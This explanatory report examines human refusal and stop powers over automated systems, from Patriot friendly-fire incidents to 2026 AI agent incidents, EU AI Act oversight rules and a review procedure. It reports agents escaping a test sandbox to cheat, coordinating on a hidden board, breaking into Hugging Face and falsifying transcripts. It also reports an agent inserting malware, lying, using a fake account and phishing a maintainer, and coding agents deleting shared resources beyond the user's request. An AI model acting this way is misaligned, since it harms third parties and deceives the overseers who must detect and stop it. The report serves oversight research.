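| Refuses, but the link to the weapon is broken | Does not fire | Fires |

Designers can change the last result by making the weapon stop when it loses contact. The two arrangements give the same result when the operator is attentive and the link works, but they differ when the operator is slow, distracted or cut off, which is when a reviewer is most likely to be called in.

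Requiring an operator's consent isn't always safer. If a ballistic missile is heading for a camp and the defense system can't fire without consent, an operator who freezes leaves everyone there undefended. Hawley considers these engagements too complex and too short for a person to approve each step, and he thinks a mass attack could overwhelm operators who tried.

The arrangements also leave different evidence. When an operator consents, a computer can log the action. Under a veto arrangement, an operator who judged the target hostile leaves the same empty record as one who had fallen asleep, so a reviewer has to look for occasions when someone stopped the system.

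### One minute for the Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a US Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both men on board. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry. The battery's crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic IFF (identification friend or foe) query, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and got no reply. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the airmen didn't know about. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.

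The crew had little else to check the symbol against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had focused on generic threats, not on false alarms or the threats specific to Iraq. The board concluded that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

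Waiting would therefore probably have saved the two airmen. The crew seem to have had the authority to wait, since the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence and the board mentions no order to fire. But they lacked the information that could have justified waiting, and the delay might have killed them if the symbol had been right, so they had no effective way to refuse.

The published findings leave the operating mode unclear. The Ministry of Defence wrote that the crew launched the missile, which suggests consent. However, Hawley writes that a change made after this incident let Patriot "remain" in automatic mode. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, described the operating protocol in the Iraq war as "largely automatic". An outsider can't tell from this whether someone approved the shot or let it happen. (The British board also listed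 "autonomous" operation as a factor, but it meant that the battery was working without its own links to headquarters.)

US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", followed the procedures and rules of engagement, and not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This finding settles whether to punish the crew, but not whether they could have refused to fire. If they did everything the Army asked of them and still killed two allies, having a human in the process offered no protection against this kind of error. The British board's findings were closer to the question of refusal, because they listed the training, the firing doctrine and the rules themselves as contributory factors.

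### An order that fired a missile

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look at any target before Patriot engaged it. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. This added a consent step to a system that otherwise gave operators only a veto.

On 2 April, Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready in preparation for an engagement, but the batteries were in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker, searching for the missile, instead found a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

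Hawley writes that the director either didn't know that his order would lead to a launch or forgot it under pressure. In a log, the order followed by the launch would look like a human decision to fire. A reviewer who finds an approval should also ask whether the person knew what it would set off. A separate firing command would have made it much clearer to the director, and to anyone who later read the log, whether he was ordering a launch.

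The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different account from Central Command. Two batteries and a command centre mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, each report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched. Unlike the first account, this one has a person choosing to fire. The two might be reconcilable if Central Command described the director's order by its effect, and a recording of the order would probably settle the question. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its summary, which didn't explain why the operators misidentified the jet.

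The operators gave too much weight to the agreement between the batteries. Two radars of the same type that run the same software can make the same mistake, so a second battery's report is weaker confirmation than an independent observation. Agreement between two reviewers in an office is similarly weak when both look at the same score.

Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight, so the last reversible point came shortly before impact. An Army board concluded that the director had enough evidence to terminate the engagement after launch and recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command's spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted.

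The board was right to look beyond the launch. But evidence that investigators assemble over months may have reached the director in fragments, or on a screen he wasn't watching. To judge whether he could have refused, a reviewer would have to reconstruct what he could see during each second of the missile's flight.

The Air Force then barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without approval from its own controllers. Hawley thinks this strict consent requirement effectively took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission. No more ballistic missiles came, which he attributes to luck.

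### Right about flights, wrong about alarms

Patriot's record partly justified training crews to trust it. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition sorties and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending. Patriot engaged all nine missiles, and the board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Patriot also fired at two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 coalition sorties.

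An operator deciding whether to fire needs to know what share of the system's targets are friendly. Patriot engaged eleven targets, and two were friendly, so 18 percent of its engagements were mistakes. Eleven is a small sample, but the same problem arises whenever friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles, because even a very rare error then produces a sizeable share of the alarms. Suppose a system recognises every missile and mistakes only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights, it would raise about four false alarms and nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong.

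The Defense Science Board concluded that the automatic protocol was suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft, and it called for more operator oversight and control. Hawley agrees that crews must learn to doubt the system, but he is pessimistic about how well anyone can supervise it. An Army general told Hawley's laboratory that the job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at staying alert for that long, and they then have only a minute to work out what is happening.

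Army instructors now include incidents like those of 2003 in training and teach crews to question how Patriot has classified a target. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that training was not much longer, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

Patriot used rules written by engineers, not machine learning. The rules specified which flight characteristics would classify an object as an anti-radiation missile, so the British board could determine that they covered missiles from all over the world and were far too broad for the threat from Iraq. A learned classifier may contain no such rule to read, and investigators might have to test it on many similar flights to discover what it reacts to.

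The inquiries are still useful because most of the crews' problems had little to do with how the software reached its result. The crews saw a label they had learned to trust, had almost nothing to check it against and had a minute to act. A machine-learning system could put them in the same position. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the military is now bringing AI into a wider range of operations than earlier, more bounded autonomous systems covered. If so, Patriot may have been one of the easier systems to supervise.

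### What "appropriate" human judgment requires

US policy on such weapons is in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if the operator can override it, including by a veto. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected.

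The policy dates from 2012. Breaking Defense reports that the 2023 revision added a working group and a flowchart for approving new weapons, but no major new limits on developing them.

The word "appropriate" is hard to interpret. According to the US Congressional Research Service (2026), human judgment in this sense means broad involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and doesn't require manual control of it. A commander who switches a system to automatic for one night and one stretch of airspace may therefore have exercised the required judgment before any target appears. This is a defensible way to use a missile shield, but the commander has to make the judgment before anyone can know that a returning Tornado jet will have a broken transponder.

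Hawley writes that for about 20 years, systems like Patriot had to operate under a similar requirement, "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. In his experience it had little impact, and people thought little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" was enough to meet it.

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy* by the Washington think tank CSIS. The deadline was 3 September, but no new text seems to be public.

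The Pentagon's targeting doctrine has moved towards the veto arrangement, at least on paper. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the military approved a revision in April 2026 that describes humans as initiating actions in current practice and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Monitoring could mean less than a veto if the person watching has no time or means to stop an action. The revision also acknowledges that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas.

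A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets. The doctrine doesn't contradict this, since it presents the change as a future one. But outsiders can't check the claim, because the new doctrine isn't public and the latest public version is from 2018. Even if the official is right, "in the loop" could describe a person who approves every target after two seconds.

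### Telling a refusal from a habit

The 2023 directive would not help a reviewer much in assessing that person, because it governs what a weapon must allow its operators to do and does not cover whether they weigh each target.

Rules that a US Senate panel has approved would go further. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, in Arms Control Today, reports that weapons would need a way to intervene or terminate, a fail-safe that returns manual control, and adequate monitoring data for the people in charge. Developers or operators would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

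Such records would show why the software picked a target, which the inquiries of 2003 had to reconstruct. To show how the operator assessed that choice, the log would also have to include what was on her screen, when it appeared, what she opened or queried, and every engagement that she or a colleague stopped.

Crews may halt engagements too rarely for a reviewer to judge a particular crew by its record. Patriot engaged only eleven targets in the war, and a crew could serve for years without a real alarm. The military can test crews in a simulator by planting false tracks among realistic ones. The instructor can also cut the radio link or withhold the IFF codes to see whether the crew still waits. The simulator can't reproduce the fear of a real attack, so crews will probably find it easier to hold fire there than in combat.

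The results would probably be secret, like the full Defense Science Board report, because an enemy could learn from them which false tracks American crews believe. An inspector general or a congressional committee could still read them, but the families of people killed by mistake could not.

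## AI agents: stopping a process that is already running

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by running commands, editing files and sending messages on its own. It may take thousands of actions over several days, whereas a Patriot crew has about a minute to judge one target. Nobody can judge every action an agent takes, so overseeing one mostly means noticing that something has gone wrong and stopping the agent before it does more damage. In July 2026, OpenAI took a week to find out that its own agents had attacked another company.

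### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack by having agents solve security puzzles in a closed environment. Some of the puzzles were probably impossible. Looking for ways to cheat, agents escaped the environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, or about one every six seconds for five days. About 700 of them joined the attack.

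OpenAI published a technical report in August with a detailed timeline:

| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to the hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage. Responders find that agents have taken over an internal service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
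| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain internal data from Hugging Face |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | The attack ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to ask about its own data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert reports unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the test |
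| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack |

OpenAI could have ended its own test at any time between 11 and 13 July, but nobody there knew about the attack. The attack ended without anyone deciding to stop it. METR found that it wound down after many agents' runs terminated on 12 July, but doesn't know why so many ended then. A reviewer who sees in a log that an agent stopped shouldn't assume that a person stopped it.

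On 19 July, five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the test. In that time, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets on OpenAI's systems. The response was slow, but one at the same speed would have prevented most of the damage to Hugging Face if an alert had come when the break-in began. Staff would have begun stopping the agents at 10:12 on 11 July, about six hours before the agents ran their first command on Hugging Face's servers.

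The last reversible point depends on what the agents took. Hugging Face can make a stolen password useless by replacing it, but it can't undo the copying of its private source code, which agents downloaded in the first hour of 13 July. To prevent that loss, OpenAI had to stop the agents within about 44 hours of the start of the break-in. It began to stop its test more than six days after that deadline, so a faster stop button would have made no difference to Hugging Face.

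### When people see an alert and carry on

OpenAI detected some of its agents' activity before the attack. Around 26 May, one team saw an agent use a message board and noticed forbidden internet access. Another team, investigating the June alert, learned that agents were using an improvised message board. Yet in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or what the communication between agents meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

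Before the tests resumed, the July responders knew that agents had taken control of a system that was not part of their task. That was a good reason to keep the tests off until someone had read what the agents were writing to each other, which would have brought the message board to the leaders' attention. This was harder to judge at the time than it looks in hindsight. An alert about hacking can look like a sign that a hacking test is working, and the responders had already blocked the weakness they found and reported it to the software's maker.

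The on-call staff's advice in June doesn't show who could have overruled it. OpenAI now plans to specify who decides whether to pause a test, isolate a system or restart it. It also uses automated monitors that read the agents' reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If staff receive an urgent alert and can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

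Under the rule, the test would need a person's clearance to continue after an alert, which brings it closer to a consent arrangement. The rule still depends on what counts as a false alarm. The June alert was correct, but a responder could have called it false because hacking was the purpose of the test. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. METR's investigation didn't cover OpenAI's response or its planned remedies.

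### What keeps running after a stop

OpenAI had blocked new launches of the test by 20 July. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything using the model family behind most of the attack was shut down. That report was wrong. On 29 July, OpenAI found another version from the same family still running, with little traffic, and shut it down.

Ending a run also leaves behind whatever the agent has created. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had set up. On 19 July, agents in another run had regained access using material left by agents from the earlier attack. To tell whether a stop worked, a reviewer therefore needs to know when someone triggered it and which accounts, files and other running copies remained afterwards.

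METR found small falsified passages in about 7 percent of the agent transcripts it examined. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its monitors see, so METR and OpenAI may be describing different records. Either way, a reviewer should compare an agent's transcript with logs from a system that the agent could not alter, such as those of the company it contacted.

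### A change that a maintainer refused

Later that month, people outside another test were able to refuse an agent's action. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models' hacking skills with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how an agent running Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source program.

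Anyone can propose a change to the program, myNetwork, on the code-sharing site GitHub, but the change takes effect only if the program's maintainer accepts it. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, came across the agent's proposal and warned the maintainer that it contained malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The agent denied this, altered the code and opened a second account to vouch for the first. Demir thought he was dealing with people and began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, asked an AI model to help him evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the proposal. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent spent 34 hours on the attempt.

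The maintainer could refuse the change effectively. He or she had the authority to reject it, could do so by closing the proposal, and faced no deadline except the agent's insistence. Demir had no power to reject the change, but he could give the maintainer the missing information on a public discussion page. At OpenAI, by contrast, the people in charge had not learned why the message board mattered. The code would also have stayed out of the program if the maintainer had been away and done nothing.

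This protection works only as long as the agent can't accept its own proposal. SC Media also reports that the agent emailed the maintainer to try to steal login details that would have let it do so. The agent could then have overridden the maintainer's refusal, and GitHub's log would have shown an acceptance from the maintainer's account.

An outsider can check this refusal unusually well. GitHub's pages show what the agent proposed, why Demir objected and what the maintainer did. The agent edited some of its earlier activity to make it look harmless, so copies made at the time are better evidence than the current page. Reuters checked Demir's account against archived messages and emails from those days, according to the Reuters story that NDTV published as *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*.

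People may not usually catch such attempts. Demir found the proposal by chance while looking for projects to improve his CV, after companies had turned him down for more than 20 internships. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier" that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

The maintainer could reject the code but couldn't switch off the agent, whereas AISI could end the runs. It ended all of them within an hour of an alert on the morning of 28 July. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, and AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs. The alert came from general security monitoring, and the test was not monitored as it ran. AISI is now adding monitoring that can flag or block an action immediately.

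### Mistakes in ordinary work

Most people who use an agent are more likely to face a misunderstanding than an attack. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from an internal log about Claude Code, the company's programming agent. When one user asked it to "clean up old branches", it issued a command to delete branches (separate lines of work on a program) from a shared server. When another user asked it to cancel a job, it chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete that. In a third case, it tried to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a live database.

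The last reversible point in each case depends on what someone else has kept:

| Action | When it becomes irreversible |
|---|---|
| Deleting a shared branch | When the last copy is gone, for example from a colleague's laptop |
| Deleting a running job | Immediately for any results that the job has not saved |
| Changing a live database | Immediately for data that the change destroys and no backup contains |

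A developer who notices the missing branch the next day may therefore lose nothing, while the owner of the job may lose three days of computation before she knows anything has happened. To protect the job, someone has to refuse the command before it runs. A common safeguard is a prompt that asks the user's permission.

### Why people approve almost every prompt

By default, Claude Code originally asked before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93 percent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's article on how it built auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a newer figure of 97 percent.

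This override rate, like any other, doesn't show whether people approved commands they should have rejected, and Anthropic acknowledges that most of the commands were probably safe. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work, so they evidently read some requests. But a user may reject a plan because she prefers a different design, so these rejections are weak evidence that users would notice a dangerous command.

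Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which a research firm had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own files are at risk. That may have made them careless, though they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it wanted to replace the prompts. The exact rate may not carry over to real work, but the artificial setting alone can't easily explain the drop from 17 to 5 percent, since the setting was the same early and late.

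People learn to approve prompts when the commands are nearly always harmless. Suppose a developer answers 100 prompts a day and one command in 1,000 is dangerous. She meets a dangerous one about every ten working days, after approving about 999 harmless ones. If she catches 5 percent of the dangerous commands, she will refuse one about every 200 working days. Adding prompts for harmless commands gives her more chances to refuse but makes her less likely to refuse a dangerous command.

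Many users also turn the prompts off. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. To find out whether someone could have refused a deletion, a reviewer therefore has to check that session's settings, because the product's manual shows only that a prompt was available.

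### A second model instead of a prompt

In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a mode in which a second AI model, rather than the user, checks riskier commands before they run and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. Claude Code then looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it hands the decisions back to the user, or stops if no user is present. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans in August. Developers can also run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent's mistakes can affect.

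In the experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent. The testers refused only six of the 116 it missed, so having both check every command would have stopped 943. People might do better if they saw only a few difficult cases a day, but the experiment didn't test that.

Auto mode also raised few false alarms, wrongly blocking 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff in an earlier evaluation. But it missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had exceeded what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user.

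When auto mode lets a command through, no person has had a chance to refuse it. The user chose the task and settings beforehand and can interrupt the agent if she is watching. Auto mode may well be safer than showing her a prompt she would have approved without reading, but an organisation that uses it can't describe each action as human-approved.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his own coding but switches back to manual review when the agent's work affects other teams. This is a sensible way to limit approval requests, because a developer who has to approve only actions that others can't easily undo sees few requests and has a reason to read them.

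### A stop drill

A company can find out how fast it can stop an agent by trying it without warning the staff on duty. Suppose a retailer uses an agent to delete duplicate customer records. For the drill, the company makes a full copy of its database and gives the agent a faulty instruction, so that it deletes 30 genuine records a minute from the copy. The usual alerts go to the usual people, and an observer writes down the times:

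| Time | Event | Records lost since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The agent deletes the first genuine record | 0 |
| 14:40 | An employee reads the alert | 1,200 |
| 14:52 | She reaches the manager who may order a stop | 360 |
| 14:55 | She presses "Stop", and the screen shows "Stopped" | 90 |
| 15:09 | The last deletion takes effect | 420 |

The copy lost 2,070 records, 1,200 of them before anyone knew, although the company could truthfully report that it stopped the agent three minutes after the order. Letting the employee stop the agent without calling her manager would save 360 records, and cutting the time until she reads the alert from 40 minutes to ten would save 900.

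The last 420 deletions ran because the agent had already queued them, and the button didn't clear the queue. The observer finds them only because he takes the time of the last action from the database's log, not the agent's screen. A similar problem could have arisen at Anthropic, where an agent in a long session had queued deletions that would have ended other people's running jobs, but auto mode caught them before they ran. The observer should also look for helper agents that the first one started, scheduled tasks, and any accounts or passwords that still work.

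Drills should include nights and weekends. OpenAI's alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends, and the last arrived at five in the morning in San Francisco, where the company is based. AISI's alert came on a Tuesday morning. The timing may explain part of the difference between five and a half hours and one hour, though neither organisation gives it as a reason.

The retailer must then test whether it can undo the damage. It restores the previous night's backup to the copy and finds 1,990 of the 2,070 records. Customers had created the other 80 accounts that morning, so those records were permanently lost when the agent deleted them. The retailer can restore the rest until it discards the backup. If it keeps backups for seven days, it couldn't restore those records after a delay like OpenAI's. OpenAI connected the break-in with its own agents nine days after the break-in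 began.

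## A review procedure, with a worked example

A stop drill needs an agent that is still in use and a company that agrees to the test. Most reviews start later, with a complaint about one decision and whatever records are left. The reviewer can borrow questions from the law and from researchers' checklists, but most of these questions are meant for people who build or run AI systems and give little help in judging a past decision.

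### What the AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the provision on human oversight as amended in July 2026. A provider must deliver a high-risk system in such a way that the people who oversee it can do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
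- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The last two items are the powers to refuse a final action and to stop a process. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

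Article 14 doesn't set a minimum time per case or protect an overseer who refuses. It deals with how providers design a system, but the buying organisation decides how many people watch it. As Bauer summarises Article 26, the buyer must assign competent, trained staff with sufficient authority. A vendor could therefore supply a working override button to an agency that gives its staff no time to use it. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that the law requires a capability but regulators mostly see procedure, such as training records, which is a poor proxy for that capability.

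The Act's logging rules give a reviewer limited help. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists three purposes for the logs: identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the product after its sale, and monitoring its operation. A log could arguably serve all three without recording whether an official opened a file. For remote biometric identification, the logs must also record who verified a result, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.12*. Bernstein's compliance guide, *EU AI Act Article 12 evidence pack*, gives six months as the minimum retention period.

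Most of these duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It comes from the same package as the proposed changes to the GDPR but is a separate law. It postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for fields such as employment, migration and access to essential services, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A reviewer looking at a decision from 2026 can draw questions from Article 14, but usually can't find that an organisation has breached it.

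European standards bodies are drafting a standard on oversight. DIN, the German body, published the draft as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August and took comments until 7 October. It has clauses on reaction time, overload, testing for automation bias, and how a person disregards, overrides or reverses an output. Article 14 leaves out time and overload, so the clauses on these could matter a good deal. But DIN describes the draft as mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so it may do little about how many staff a buyer assigns. CEN's companion draft on logging, also titled *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May. It is not yet a harmonised standard, the kind that lets a company presume it complies with the Act.

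### Checks on paper and checks by experiment

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into checks. It distinguishes *controls*, which examine procedures and documents, from *tests*, which measure what happens under specified conditions. All seven of its checks on human oversight are controls, including the one that confirms an operator can take over at any time. For technical robustness, it lists stress tests, simulated attacks and deliberate fault injection. There is no obvious reason to test only the machine this way, since seeding errors into a person's queue is also fault injection.

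Gaube and colleagues developed the most detailed tool, a template. An organisation first describes the task, the AI system, the people who work with it and the rules they follow. It then describes the goals of the oversight, any technology that supports it, who the overseers are and what authority they have. Finally, it sets out how the overseers monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. Gaube and colleagues filled in the template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics.

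The hiring example concerns software that scores recorded job interviews. A hiring manager may ignore a score and assess the applicant independently, and a warning tool alerts the manager to poor audio or a bad transcription. The completed template lists large numbers of applicants and limited time as a risk to this oversight. It also shows that each of the two designated overseers might leave the job to the other.

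A completed template gives a reviewer names, powers and reporting lines in one place. It has entries for how often overseers intervene, but none for the moment after which intervening no longer helps. It also records what the organisation intends. In *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, Shankar S distinguishes governance that an organisation has approved from governance it can show was operating when it made a decision. In its draft, which he quotes, the Board asks for "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". The word "incentive" covers what an overseer could lose by refusing, which Article 14 doesn't mention.

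Even a cooperative organisation may be unable to obtain some evidence. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that a company that builds recruitment software on another firm's language model may not get the technical information it needs to demonstrate compliance. The employer who buys the software then has trouble overseeing it.

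### LUMINA-30

LUMINA-30, a non-binding reference from an independent project, includes a checklist for past incidents. The checklist covers whether humans could stop the process, whether they could refuse the final action, whether the refusal was verifiable, and whether the AI's output was advisory or became the final rationale. The project does not claim that any institution has endorsed or adopted LUMINA-30.

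Reviewers answer each item with "yes", "no" or "not verifiable". They classify a refusal as effective only if they can verify four conditions: an identifiable person had real authority, the refusal would have come before the last reversible point, someone could have carried it out in time, and documents confirm all this. If any condition is unconfirmed, they treat the case as one without effective refusal. LUMINA-30 adds that this result doesn't prove legal liability, intent or a technical defect.

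The checklist is useful because it makes the reviewer write down the last reversible point and the missing records. However, it can give two different results the same label. An agency whose records prove that nobody had time to refuse gets much the same result as one that lost its records, although the first needs more staff and the second needs a better archive.

It also ties the power to refuse to the reason for the decision. Under LUMINA-30's *AI Output as Final Rationale Check*, reviewers may still find an effective refusal when the AI's output was the main reason, provided that an independent refusal remained available. That exception is necessary because someone who follows a score out of habit may still have been able to refuse.

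### The procedure and the case

The following order takes the useful parts of these tools and keeps missing evidence apart from contrary evidence:

1. Name the final action and the last reversible point.
2. Name the people who could have refused.
3. Check the five conditions of an effective refusal for each of them.
4. Grade the evidence.
5. Apply the tests of final rationale.
6. Find that an effective refusal was shown, not shown or disproved.

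This example uses an invented national benefits agency. Each morning, software goes through the payments due the next day and proposes 1,800 suspensions. Two officers work on them for six hours each. For every case, the screen shows the software's two-line summary, a link to the file, and the buttons "Approve" and "Hold". At 17:00 the agency sends the bank the next day's payments, leaving out everyone whose suspension an officer has approved and everyone whose case nobody has answered.

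On Tuesday 3 March the agency suspended a woman's housing benefit. The summary mentioned an unexplained deposit of 1,900 euros. Her file contained a letter from her sister, received two weeks earlier, confirming that the money was a loan for a car repair. The agency paid the woman on 19 March after she complained, and told her that an officer had examined her case. In June, a reviewer from the national audit office checks whether that officer could have refused the suspension.

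### The deadline and the people

The final action was Wednesday's missed payment, and the last reversible point was Tuesday at 17:00. The payment on 19 March was a repair. The reviewer should settle these points before reading the agency's account, because an organisation with a good appeals department has a reason to describe the suspension as provisional.

Stopping the process is a separate question. Holding back the whole list would not have got the woman paid. The head of department could have saved her payment by switching off the software before the morning run, but he had no reason to do so that day. A stop drill could show how quickly he can switch it off when he does have a reason.

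The staff rota and the software's access rights give the reviewer three people who could have refused this suspension: the two officers and their team leader, who can reverse any approval until 17:00. Appeals staff come too late. The reviewer checks the conditions for each person separately:

| Condition | The two officers | The team leader |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | May hold a case on any ground | May reverse any approval |
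| Information | Can open the full file with one click | Sees daily totals, and files that officers refer to her |
| Time | 24 seconds per case | About an hour in the afternoon |
| Means | "Hold" keeps the payment on the list | Can edit the list until 17:00 |
| Cost | No targets, no known penalties | No known penalties |

The team leader had no information about the woman's case because nobody referred it to her. Only the officers remain to be considered, and they meet every condition except perhaps having enough time.

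### Twenty-four seconds

Two officers working six hours each have 43,200 seconds a day, or 24 seconds for each of the 1,800 cases. Reading a file takes five minutes. If the officers did nothing else, they could read 144 files, or 8 percent. Reading all 1,800 would take 150 hours, or a day's work for 25 officers.

They could still protect many people if they read the right files. If they glance at every case for ten seconds, that takes five hours and leaves seven, enough to read 84 files. This works if the doubtful cases look different at a glance.

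In this agency they don't, because the software that proposed the suspension also writes the summary. The woman's summary mentioned the deposit but not the letter, so her case looked like hundreds of others. To test for this problem, Shankar S proposes that a reviewer ask whether three things are independent of the system under oversight: whatever prompts a person to look closer, the information that person gets, and the ability to interrupt. Here the officers' button and the file are independent, but only the software's own summary would prompt the officers to open the file, and a system that is confidently wrong gives no such prompt.

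### Four grades of evidence

The reviewer then sorts what the agency has given her:

| Grade | Examples | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Policy documents | Manual, training plan, completed oversight template | What the agency intended |
| Logs | Times, files opened, buttons pressed | What officers did on screen |
| Behaviour | Held cases, and the payments that followed | That officers refused and that it worked |
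| Tests | Seeded errors, dummy cases, stop drills | What officers do when the output is known to be wrong |

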